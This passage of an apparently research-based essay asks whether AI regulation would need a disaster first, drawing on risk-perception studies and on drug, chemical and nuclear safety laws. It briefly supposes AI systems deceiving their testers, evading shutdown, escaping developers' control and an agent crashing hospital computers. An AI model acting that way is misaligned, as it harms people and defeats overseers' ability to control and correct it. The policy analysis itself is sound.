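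The usual mathematical description is a power function,

perceived size = *k* × (number of deaths)^β,

where *k* is a constant and β is below 1, so that the curve flattens as deaths increase. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite a related study of how people judge the death tolls of wars, which put β at 0.32. With that exponent, reducing a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 lowers its perceived size by about 2.26*k*, while reducing one from 99,000 to 98,000 lowers it by about 0.13*k*. The same thousand lives count for about 18 times as much in the smaller disaster. (The paper's own example, in which a war with nine times the deaths seems about three times as large, implies an exponent nearer 0.5 and a ratio of about 8.)

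On this curve, a larger disaster still alarms people more than a smaller one, but each additional death adds less. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, argues that the value people place on lives may even fall as the number in danger rises. Some research on charitable giving supports this. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples totalling 13,259 people, reports that larger groups of victims have a negative effect on helping.

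Later tests of the refugee experiments gave mixed results. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of them with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The plane experiment gave the same result as the original both times. In the other experiment, students had compared a programme that would save 4,500 refugees with programmes for jobs or roads, and had preferred saving the 4,500 when they were in the smaller camp. In all three repetitions, people preferred saving them when they were in the larger camp. Ziano and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including how people made the comparison and whether they put their own country first.

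Numbing therefore depends heavily on how the question is asked. When Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues showed students the three medical treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save, only about 16% ranked them by the proportion saved. In the study of wars, β rose to 0.99, making the curve almost a straight line, when people were given deaths per day instead of deaths per war. After an AI disaster, a government or a newspaper could make the same toll feel larger or smaller by choosing how to report it.

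Each of these experiments compared only a few death tolls, so none could have detected a number of deaths at which concern suddenly jumps. But a flattening curve gives no reason to expect a jump at a thousand or ten thousand deaths. It suggests that the first deaths from a new cause change people's reactions more than the same number added to a large total.

In an article for the British Academy, the psychologist Christopher Olivola attributes the flattening to the death tolls people are used to. People judge a death toll against others they know of, and most of those are small because events with few deaths are more common than events with many. His model predicts that a medium-sized disaster will shock people more in Britain, which is unused to mass deaths, than in a country that has seen many. It is unclear what people would compare an AI disaster with. Fifty deaths would look enormous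 compared with earlier chatbot failures, but not compared with a war or a pandemic.

### One named victim

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) used real money to test fundraisers' long-held belief that donors respond more to one child than to a million. In the first experiment, the researchers paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each, in one-dollar bills, to fill in an unrelated survey. Each person then received a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave facts about food shortages, such as that they affected more than three million children in Malawi. Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people tend to react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. A later experiment left out the lesson and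 gave some people a letter with both Rokia's story and the statistics.

| Average donation out of $5 | Rokia | Statistics | Rokia and statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 | |
| First experiment, after the lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 | |
| Later experiment | $2.38 | $1.14 | $1.43 |

The lesson halved the gifts to Rokia and barely changed gifts to the millions described in the statistics. Adding the statistics to Rokia's letter had a similar effect. Small and colleagues concluded that careful thought weakens sympathy for an identifiable victim without creating any for victims described by statistics. In another experiment, people who had just done arithmetic problems gave less to Rokia than people who had written down their feelings about words such as "baby".

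These findings became famous, but later research has found only a very small effect. A meta-analysis of 41 effects from 22 experiments found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people offered, which means identification explained about 0.25% of the variation in help. The largest of these experiments, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004. The effect was most reliable when the appeal asked for money and showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for being in need. Rokia's letter closely matches this description.

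Maier and colleagues then reanalysed the same experiments. They found moderate evidence that positive results were more likely to be published, and after correcting for this they estimated the correlation at 0.002. They also ran their own version of the original experiment, which *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists as a failed replication. Identifying the victim explained none of the variation in their data, or at most about 0.3% allowing for sampling error, compared with about 6% in the first experiment by Small and colleagues. A separate replication, with 1,835 Americans, tested another well-known result, in which people had offered more to save one named and photographed child than to save a group of eight. It found no effect either. The donations in that replication were imaginary, so someone could still argue that real money or a face-to-face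 request makes a difference.

So the experiments don't support the common belief that one sympathetic victim will generally move people more than a large number. They also don't refute the claim that abstract failures move nobody. Everyone who read about Rokia or about Malawi knew that real children were going hungry, and the two letters differed only in how they described the harm. An AI system that deceives its testers hasn't yet hurt anyone, and comparing reactions to a victim and a statistic doesn't show whether people care about that kind of danger.

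### Dread, the unknown and small accidents

Psychologists have studied why some technologies frighten people more than others. In research that began in the 1970s, Slovic and others asked experts, students, members of the League of Women Voters and members of a civic club to judge the risk of thirty activities and technologies. Participants also rated each one on nine characteristics, such as whether people took the risk voluntarily, whether they could control it and whether it might kill many people at once. All four groups rated these characteristics similarly. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end on every undesirable characteristic. People's judgements of risk depended on much more than the number of deaths, including whether a technology or activity threatened future generations.

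Many of these characteristics go together. For instance, the risks people find hard to control tend to be ones they think could cause a catastrophe. Slovic's review of the research, *Perception of risk* (1987), describes how factor analysis, a statistical technique, reduced the ratings mainly to two dimensions. He called the first "dread risk", which is high when people feel that a hazard is uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal and unfair in who bears it. The second, "unknown risk", is high when a hazard is new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to show its effects. Dread risk mattered more for politics, because the higher a hazard scored on it, the more people wanted strict regulation.

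The two dimensions help to explain signal value. A train crash may kill many people but cause little alarm beyond their families and friends, because everyone thinks they understand trains and the crash barely changes their beliefs about the chance of another. People don't know how often to expect accidents in nuclear reactors or genetic engineering laboratories, so they may take even a small one as a sign that the experts don't understand the system and that something much worse is coming. Slovic's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which caused no immediate deaths but had enormous consequences for the industry.

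This reasoning can be correct, because Bayes' rule gives the same answer if one begins with little evidence about a technology's safety. When a technology has run for decades with a known accident rate, one more accident barely changes the estimate. But if a technology is a year old and its makers had called a certain failure nearly impossible, one such failure should change the estimate a great deal, even if nobody was hurt. The sceptical forecasters who met in 2023 responded similarly to the prospect of a finding that AI could evade shutdown.

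AI seems likely to score high on both dimensions when people think of a system that escapes human control. It scores lower when they think of a familiar chatbot that they choose to use for writing emails. An incident may therefore have less signal value if it involves a product that people use every day and expect to make errors, as the jokes about Microsoft's Sydney suggest. People also consider AI's benefits. In one comparison of AI experts with the general public, the public gave perceived risk about half as much weight as perceived benefit in their overall judgement of the technology, and the experts gave it about a third as much.

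*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) covers something that people's ratings of a hazard do not show, which is what happens after an accident, when people hear about it through newspapers, campaigners and officials. It tries to explain why events that experts considered minor often caused strong public concern and large effects on society and the economy. In this account, journalists and interest groups select and interpret what they pass on, institutions respond, and the responses have further effects, such as lawsuits or a loss of trust in a whole industry. The same process can also reduce public concern.

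This framework, in which society can either amplify or dampen any risk, helps to explain how a harmless event could lead to a law, but it can fit almost every outcome after the fact. To use it to predict something about AI, one would have to say beforehand which organisations would take up an incident and how much the public trusted them. For example, people might suspect that a company's report of its own model misbehaving in a test was marketing, but they might not suspect this of the same finding from a government laboratory.

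### Messages about AI

Research on AI itself has mostly tested how people react to messages about it rather than to accidents. Some critics say that debate about extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much various risks worried them.

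The headlines about catastrophe increased worry about catastrophe without reducing worry about present harms. But whatever they had read, people worried much more about present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Hoes said in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay defending attention to existential risk, notes that she dismissed such risk as "sci-fi doom" when she publicised the results. Any bias she had would therefore have favoured the hypothesis that her experiments rejected.

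A few headlines about a harm that hasn't happened were enough to increase concern, which counts against an extreme version of the claim about abstract dangers. The result is compatible with a milder version, because people remained much more concerned about everyday harms than about existential risk. Headlines are also a weak stimulus, and people answered questions right after reading them, so the experiments do not show whether the extra worry lasted a week or would have persisted after people heard an argument about the cost of regulation.

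*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement, more because of psychology than because of the quality of the argument. The paper says that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling, and see no obvious place for themselves in a story about the end of humanity. Trippenbach and colleagues say that concern rises more when campaigners talk about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health, and that tests of messages on 1,063 respondents support this.

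Their conclusion fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about present harms. But the work is a preprint by people who work for a foundation, a campaign agency and a think tank that have an interest in mobilising the public, so it needs independent confirmation. Alarm about present harms may also do little for anyone who wants rules on the most dangerous systems. A person who fears losing a job to AI may support retraining or a tax on automation, neither of which would stop an AI system from escaping its developers' control. Concern about a concrete harm will carry over to the larger danger only if the two are similar enough.

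Both sets of experiments varied what people read about AI in general. To test the claim about disasters more directly, researchers would need to vary one detail at a time in reports of a single invented incident. Some participants might read that an AI agent had shut down a hospital's computers and that ten patients had died, others that staff had restored the system before anyone was harmed. A third group could read about the ten deaths but with a human hacker directing the agent. Researchers could then ask about belief in a larger danger separately from support for a particular rule, and see whether the deaths, the outage or the cause affected the answers.

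### Sympathy and support for a rule

Donations are a poor measure of political opinion. Someone who gives two dollars to Rokia helps her directly, without anyone losing anything more. A rule on AI imposes costs on companies and perhaps on users, and it helps people who may never know they were in danger. The older experiments also drew most of their participants from students and people who happened to be on a campus.

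Sympathy for a victim may even weaken support for a policy. Some communication researchers have found that stories about one person in need produce less support for policies to help such people than statistics about the whole problem do, plausibly because a detailed story leads the audience to ask what that person or the family should have done differently. Statistics make it harder to blame one individual. When a person dies after long conversations with a chatbot, for instance, some readers will see a defective product and others a private tragedy. A campaigner who wants a law would then need to connect the death to others like it, so that people see it as evidence about the product.

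Legislators also encounter a disaster differently from people filling in a questionnaire. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked some students to imagine themselves as government officials, but these officials had no party, voters or lobbyists. Real officials hear from both sides for months and see the harm alongside the cost of preventing it and other demands on the same budget. In the experiments, numbing was less common when people could compare the options side by side. This might help the victims of a large disaster, because officials who compare numbers carefully would treat them more consistently, but it would do less for a warning that relied on surprise.

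Politicians can act on what they think voters feel without feeling it themselves. An experiment that measured only voters could therefore still provide some evidence about the pressure on a legislature, but not about how much pressure would make it act.

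## Laws that followed deaths: medicines, chemicals and Chernobyl

Legislatures passed several well-known safety laws under pressure after people died. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), an article on American drug law, notes that scholars commonly say new regulation follows a crisis, a tragedy or a scandal. In this "tragedy narrative", a dramatic event shows people what can go wrong in an unregulated market, they protest, and elected officials respond with a law. The article's examples include the drug thalidomide and the gas leak at Bhopal. But the narrative starts with the event, so it leaves out what legislators were already arguing about.

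### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In 1933 the United States still regulated medicines under a 1906 law that banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs but let companies sell new ones without testing them. Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture in the Roosevelt administration, organised a group to write a replacement, and Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced the bill that June. In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, Cavers, a law professor who had helped to draft the bill, calls what followed "a campaign of attrition".

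The bill affected makers of food, drugs and cosmetics, who operated in nearly every congressional district. Newspapers feared losing advertising, and apple growers objected to limits on pesticide residues. The Senate passed a version in 1935 and the House passed its own in 1936, but the bill died in a dispute over which agency should police advertising. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, but the House did not act on it that year. The New York Times seems to have put the bill on its front page only once in the five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

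In June 1937, a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that worked well against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, then sent out 633 shipments. Nobody had checked whether the solvent was poisonous, and the law didn't require anyone to. The first shipments left in early September. On 11 October, doctors in Tulsa reported several deaths to the American Medical Association, whose laboratory identified the poison.

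The elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children in 15 states, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Many of the children had only had sore throats. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforced the 1906 law, sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles, and they recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The FDA had legal grounds to seize the product only because Massengill had called it an "elixir" rather than a "solution". "Elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not.

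President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports. It required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The earlier bills had no such clause, and Cavers thought the disaster could quite possibly have happened even if Congress had passed one of them. Copeland introduced a separate bill on new drugs soon after the deaths, and a fuller House version went into the main bill. The deaths therefore changed what the law required as well as when Congress passed it.

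They had much less effect on the other disputes. In January 1938, three months after the first reports, the House voted to leave drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which had industry support, and the Senate gave way in March. On 1 June, the House approved a provision that the apple growers wanted, which would have let any federal district court block a regulation nationwide. Negotiators from the two chambers later softened it.

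According to an official FDA history, public outcry reshaped the drug provisions and pushed the bill through Congress. Cavers, writing a few months after the law passed, thought that most of the public had never heard of the bill, and suspected that few people knew there was a new law. He had seldom doubted that some law would pass, because the industries feared that killing the bill outright would make customers suspicious. He admits to being a biased judge. Both accounts could be true if people were outraged by the deaths but didn't follow the legislation. Congress clearly noticed the deaths, since both chambers asked the Department of Agriculture for a report on them.

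Other medicines were killing people too. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, said after the elixir disaster that a drug called dinitrophenol had caused many deaths and cases of blindness over several years and was still doing so. He also listed deaths from cinchophen, a painkiller that damaged the liver. Those deaths had not been enough to get the bill through. Campbell gave no totals, so we cannot rule out that the elixir killed more people. But its victims died within weeks, after taking a single product from a single company, and chemists could name the poison. The suddenness of the deaths and their clear cause probably mattered as well as their number.

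### Thalidomide

The next major American drug law began as an attack on high prices. In 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired a subcommittee on monopolies, opened hearings on the drug industry. He learned, for example, that a diabetes pill that cost one cent to make sold for 14 cents. In 1961 he introduced a bill, S. 1552, that would have required companies to license their drugs to competitors after three years for a fixed fee of 8%, and to prove that new compounds worked better than older ones (Wilkening, 2019, *The price of pills*).

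Effectiveness was originally part of the argument about prices. Companies were making trivial changes to existing molecules, patenting the results and charging more for them. A requirement that the new version work better would have made this harder. The bill also gave the FDA power to judge whether drugs worked at all. John Swann, the agency's historian, explains in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that this problem emerged during the hearings, when a former drug executive complained about misleading advertisements and then added that some of the products didn't work.

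Drug companies called the bill an attack on free enterprise, a damaging charge during the Cold War. The American Medical Association, which depended heavily on drug advertising, argued that only practising doctors could decide whether a medicine was effective. Kefauver refused to remove any of his provisions, and President Kennedy, who had narrowly won the 1960 election, didn't want to risk political support by fighting for them. The bill lacked the votes to pass.

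Thalidomide was a German sedative that companies sold in more than 40 countries, partly as a treatment for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects, including hands that grew directly from the shoulders. Swann puts the number of cases worldwide at 8,000 to 10,000, plus an unknown number of stillbirths. About 17 of the cases were in the United States. An American company applied to sell the drug in September 1960, but Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer at the FDA, repeatedly refused because the evidence of its safety was too weak. Meanwhile, the company had given the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called an investigation. About ten of the American cases came from those supplies, and in the others the parents had brought the drug from abroad.

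Doctors in Germany and Australia identified the cause in late 1961, but Congress did not act for months. Helen Taussig, an American heart specialist who had seen affected babies in Europe, told Congress about the drug in 1962. A couple of news reports followed, then the story faded. In July, Kefauver and his staff leaked an account of Kelsey's refusal to the Washington Post, which published it on the front page, and newspapers across the country took it up. Kefauver was what Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, but as well as waiting for an event to which he could attach his bill, he made sure that the public heard about one.

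Kennedy now supported the bill. With his *Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (1962), dated 3 August, he sent amendments that he said were essential to strengthen S. 1552. Both chambers passed the final bill unanimously, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October, less than three months after the Post's story. According to Time's *Medicine* (1962), the bill passed because of shock over thalidomide and panic that "it might happen here", rather than because of Kefauver's long investigation. The magazine added that congressional leaders had feared the public's anguish would turn into anger.

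The final bill left out the sections on patents and prices. *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous*, a newspaper report from the time, records that Kefauver tried and failed to add a provision to lower prices. The senators unanimously approved stricter control of drugs but were unwilling to control their prices. Companies would now have to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well controlled investigations", though they no longer had to show that it was better than older drugs. *Time* expected the law to have no effect on prices, except perhaps to raise some by a few cents.

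The new requirement for proof of effectiveness would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug seemed to work well as a sedative. The danger was its side effects, and Kelsey had blocked it under the 1938 law, which Congress passed after the elixir deaths. Other parts of the new law matched the case better. A company now had to give the FDA evidence from animal tests before trying a drug on people, and patients had to consent to take part in a trial. The agency also had to approve each drug explicitly, whereas under the old law drugs were approved automatically after 60 days unless officials objected.

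An accident can therefore help pass a rule that addresses a different problem, as long as the two seem related. Voters frightened of dangerous medicines could easily be persuaded to support a rule against useless ones, but a limit on patents had no obvious connection with birth defects. A law that followed an AI accident might likewise be mostly about something else that legislators had already been trying to regulate.

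### Bhopal and West Virginia

On the night of 2 December 1984, a cloud of methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India. Thousands of people died, and estimates of the total still vary widely. The American company Union Carbide held a majority stake in the firm that ran the plant. By then, campaigners in the United States had spent several years arguing that people had a right to know which dangerous chemicals nearby factories used. New Jersey had adopted a right-to-know law in 1983, but no federal law gave communities an equivalent right.

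Congress held hearings after Bhopal but did not pass a law in the months that followed. Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate, the gas that leaked at Bhopal, at a plant in Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985, a different toxic chemical leaked from that plant. About 135 people went to hospital and nobody died. President Reagan signed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in October 1986. It required companies to report the hazardous chemicals they stored and released, and local authorities to plan for accidents. It did not limit how much of any chemical a factory could keep.

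The law came 22 months after the Bhopal leak, which killed thousands of people, and 14 months after the leak in Institute, West Virginia, which killed nobody. The two leaks were not independent, so this timing is weak evidence that legislators care more about how close an accident is than how many people it kills. Without Bhopal, Americans might have paid little attention to the Institute leak, because they would not have known how bad an accident at such a plant could be. The Institute leak then made it harder to believe that the danger was confined to India.

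The timing also depended on Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste. Its taxes had expired in September 1985, and Congress attached the disclosure rules to the bill renewing it. That bill was likely to pass eventually whether or not another factory leaked. The 14 months therefore don't measure how quickly the West Virginia leak produced a law, and the dates alone don't show how much either accident contributed.

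Nearly all of thalidomide's victims lived outside the United States, yet Congress passed a law within three months of the front-page story. Distance seems to matter less if people can see that the same thing might happen to them. In August 1962, Kennedy warned that the drug might still be in American medicine cabinets. AI companies often sell the same model in many countries, so people might find an overseas AI accident harder to dismiss than an accident at a foreign factory. They could still dismiss it if they blamed the local firm that had set up the system.

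### Chernobyl and Fukushima

When states agreed to the two nuclear conventions in September 1986, Chernobyl's known death toll was about 30, mostly plant workers and firefighters, which was fewer than the elixir had killed. People who say that AI needs its own Chernobyl usually have many more deaths in mind. The radiation also caused cancers in later years, and estimates of those deaths vary widely. In 1986, governments could see contamination from Ukraine and Belarus to Scandinavia and Germany, losses to farming, and the evacuation of about 116,000 people.

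When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, no general treaty required a government to warn its neighbours about a nuclear accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body linked to the United Nations, had published voluntary guidelines in 1984 and 1985 on how countries should exchange information and help one another. The Soviet government said nothing at first. Two days after the explosion, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormally high radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it. Soviet officials did not give a full account until a meeting with the IAEA in August.

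The fallout crossed borders, which gave many governments a direct interest in a treaty. They could make their own reactors safer without one, but their laws could not require another country to report an accident. Investigators could also trace the radioactive material to a Soviet reactor, so the Soviet Union could play down the accident but could not plausibly deny having caused it. Its silence showed the need for a rule requiring countries to report accidents.

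The Convention on Early Notification now required states to report accidents that might affect other countries. The Convention on Assistance set out how they could ask for and provide help. The IAEA did much to produce both agreements so quickly. The Soviet Union was already a member, so no Western government had to persuade it to join a new forum during the Cold War. The agency also had experts whom both sides trusted, and staff who could draft a treaty. Other bodies were less suitable because a veto could have paralysed the UN Security Council and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development did not include the Soviet Union.

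Nobody can know how long the negotiations would have taken without the IAEA. The Mine Ban Treaty took 14 months, even though its supporters used an unusually fast procedure. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea took nine years, but its subject is far more complicated than a duty to report accidents. Mikhail Gorbachev's government was also beginning to favour greater openness, which helped the negotiations.

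The 1986 conventions required relatively little of the states that joined. Reporting an accident costs far less than rebuilding a reactor, and neither treaty set standards for how reactors should be designed or run. States did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994. Chernobyl is therefore good evidence that an accident can quickly lead to binding rules on notification and assistance, but much weaker evidence that it can quickly lead to limits on a dangerous technology.

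In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The accident received the same maximum rating as Chernobyl, its cause was clear, and the IAEA had 25 more years of experience than it had in 1986. Yet the main international response was a non-binding action plan. One likely reason is that the fallout did little harm in other countries, because much of it blew over the Pacific. Another is that the 1986 conventions on notification and assistance had already filled the most obvious gap.

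The remaining proposals were more demanding. Switzerland proposed an amendment to strengthen the 1994 convention's requirements for reactors, but governments at a 2015 conference adopted a non-binding declaration instead. This time there had been an accident, and there was an institution and a written proposal, but governments did not agree that the proposal was worth its cost.

Germany responded very differently to the Fukushima accident. In June 2011, its parliament voted to close all of the country's reactors by the end of 2022, although the accident had happened in Japan and hurt nobody in Germany. The country had already debated and adopted a phase-out of nuclear power in 2002, under an earlier government. Angela Merkel's government had only recently extended the reactors' lives, and Fukushima led it to return to the earlier policy. The 2011 law was also the kind of backlash that some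 AI executives fear, because it ended the use of the technology instead of making it safer.

### What the four cases share

| Case | Proposal or model before the event | Harm | Binding law | Time to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | Bill before Congress since 1933 | 105 deaths, all in the United States | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, 1938 | 8 months after the first reports |
| Thalidomide | Kefauver's bill of 1961 | 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects, about 17 in the United States | Drug Amendments of 1962 | About 11 months after doctors found the cause; under 3 after the Post's story |
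| Bhopal and Institute | State right-to-know laws | Thousands of deaths in India, none in West Virginia | Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, 1986 | 22 months after Bhopal; 14 after Institute |
| Chernobyl | Voluntary IAEA guidelines | About 30 deaths in the first months; cross-border fallout | Conventions on notification and assistance, 1986 | 5 months |

In these four cases, governments did not act faster when more people had died. Chernobyl had the smallest immediate death toll and produced the quickest agreement, while Bhopal had the largest and came before the slowest law. Four cases are far too few to establish a pattern, and the intervals depend on when one starts counting.

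In each case, legislators or diplomats could adapt an existing bill, state law or set of guidelines, so they did not have to design a policy from nothing while the public was alarmed. They still changed the text. Congress added the clause on new drugs because of the elixir, and it tightened the rules on testing drugs in people because of the thalidomide scandal.

The measures that passed were also narrower than some reformers wanted. Kefauver won a requirement that drug makers prove their medicines work, but he didn't get lower prices. Americans who lived near factories were given information about the chemicals stored there, with no limits on what could be stored. If AI followed this pattern, a serious accident would be more likely to lead to compulsory testing or incident reports than to a ban on more powerful models. Germany's decision to close its reactors shows that a government can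 go much further when it has adopted such a policy before.

All four cases are famous because laws followed, so they cannot show how often a disaster leads to a law when a proposal is ready. Proposals are common, and most probably never become law, whether or not a disaster occurs. Copeland's bill was before Congress for four years while dinitrophenol was killing and blinding people.

These cases also cannot show what would have happened without the deaths. Cavers believed that Congress would have passed some drug law anyway. If he was right, the elixir only made the law come sooner and made it stronger. That law followed about a hundred deaths, which is enough to refute the claim that governments never act until thousands have died. But all four of these laws followed deaths somewhere, so they leave open whether somebody has to die first.

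## Cases that do not fit: Three Mile Island, the ozone hole and COVID-19

American regulators rewrote many of their rules after a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, although nobody died. In 1987, governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, although nobody could name a victim of the depletion. Both cases suggest that governments can act without a disaster. COVID-19 suggests that even a disaster may not be enough, because it killed millions of people and the treaty that governments wrote in response is still not in force.

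### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the cooling system of the second reactor at Three Mile Island failed, and mechanical faults and operators' mistakes made it worse. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, says in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the small releases of radiation had no detectable effect on health. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, a working paper by Poberejsky and Gex (2024), puts the average dose in the area at less than a person normally receives from background radiation in two days. The highest dose outside the plant was about the same as that from two mammograms.

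People living nearby did not know this at the time. Officials contradicted one another, and NRC staff recommended an evacuation based on incomplete and partly mistaken information. The state required evacuation plans only within five miles of the plant. On 30 March, Governor Dick Thornburgh told the few thousand pregnant women and preschool children within that distance to leave, and suggested that others within ten miles stay indoors. About 144,000 people left the area, according to the local broadcaster WITF (2019), and their cars jammed the highways. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days before the accident, so many Americans had recently seen a fictional version of such an event.

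The accident at Three Mile Island had no victims, but it was still concrete, because anyone with a television could watch families fleeing a named place. It therefore counts against the strong claim about disasters but not against the weak claim about abstract failures. It also had the high signal value that Slovic described, partly because the industry had assured the public that such an accident could not happen. AI companies have done nearly the opposite by warning of disasters themselves, so an accident might discredit them less.

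President Carter had worked on naval reactors. Poberejsky and Gex repeat an anecdote that he told his staff the Three Mile Island accident was minor, but would not say so in public because he feared the anti-nuclear wing of his party. In March he had wanted to license nuclear plants faster, but by April he was calling nuclear power a last resort. If the anecdote is true, the accident changed his policy without changing his belief about the danger.

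Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, which reported in October. The NRC then changed operator training, emergency planning and control room design, among other things. In 1980 it began to require an emergency plan for the area within about ten miles of a reactor. The NRC could issue these binding rules quickly because Congress had already given it legal power over reactors. No American agency has comparable power over AI models, so a legislature would have to act before a similar AI accident could lead to the same response.

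The Kemeny commission also told the industry to set its own standards. Within nine months of the accident, the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* by NEI, the industry's trade association. INPO inspects plants and compares their performance. The Option Space argues that it worked by peer pressure, since every member could see how it compared with the others. Although the accident at Three Mile Island hurt nobody, INPO became the model for the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which operators around the world founded after the much worse accident at Chernobyl.

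Other countries mostly studied the accident and reviewed their own plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency began sending teams to inspect plants in 1982, but only at a government's request, and no treaty followed. The Option Space attributes this to the lack of harm across borders and the United States' ability to correct its failings alone. Sweden went further. Its politicians had already been arguing about nuclear power, and after the accident they agreed to hold a referendum. In 1980 parliament decided to close the country's reactors by 2010, though a later parliament abandoned the plan.

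The American rules also met resistance once the alarm had faded. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how regulation and enforcement became stricter after the accident, and how a Republican Congress attacked them in the 1990s.

### Whether the accident stopped the building of reactors

Many people believe that Three Mile Island ended the growth of nuclear power in the United States. The NRC issued no construction permits for new reactors between 1979 and 2012, which seems to support this belief. If it is correct, Three Mile Island would be the clearest case of an accident without deaths turning a country against a technology.

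Orders for new American reactors collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the accident cannot have caused that collapse. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey and Hultman (2011) compiled a history of American reactors and found that about 40% of all cancellations came before 1979. The last order for a new reactor came in 1978, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

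Slower growth in demand for electricity explains part of that collapse. Demand grew by about 7% a year from about 1960 until the early 1970s, and by about 3% a year after the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979. At 7% a year, demand almost doubles in ten years (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97), while at 3% it grows by only about a third (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). Reactors took at least five years to build, so utilities kept finishing plants that they had planned when they expected faster growth. Utilities like to have 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand requires. In every year from 1975 until 1984, they had between 30% and 41% more.

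Interest rates also rose to about 20% around 1980, which made it ruinously expensive to borrow money to build a reactor. Some companies had started construction with as little as 10% of the design complete. Construction costs rose in France, Germany and Britain as well, without a comparable accident.

Poberejsky and Gex dispute how much this explains. They point out that if 40% of the cancellations came before the accident, most came after it. Utilities abandoned only three reactors during construction before Three Mile Island, but 32 between 1980 and 1984. Abandoning a half-built plant means writing off money already spent, so the increase looks like a response to something new. It could also be a later stage of the same slump, because a company with too much capacity will first cancel the reactors it has not started building.

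To estimate the accident's effect, Poberejsky and Gex used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to match reactor building in the United States up to 1979. They treated any later gap between the mix and the real country as the effect of the accident, and estimated that without it the United States could have had about 200 more reactors today. But the gap also includes the effects of anything else that influenced reactor building only in the United States after 1979. For example, Congress passed a law in 1978 that opened the market to independent power producers, and investors in a competitive market had to bear the risk of a reactor running over budget. The estimate of 200 is therefore probably much too high.

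The Three Mile Island accident clearly changed safety rules and delayed some plants that were under construction. Its effect on later orders is uncertain, because utilities were ordering hardly any new reactors by then. AI executives who fear that one accident could destroy their industry should be careful with this example, because the nuclear industry was already in serious financial difficulty.

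### Ozone: from a hypothesis to a treaty

Ozone depletion began as an almost perfectly abstract risk. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable gases that companies used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that these gases would drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone in a cycle:

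Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again after the reaction, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. At the time, ozone loss from CFCs was a prediction from laboratory chemistry, and nobody had measured any.

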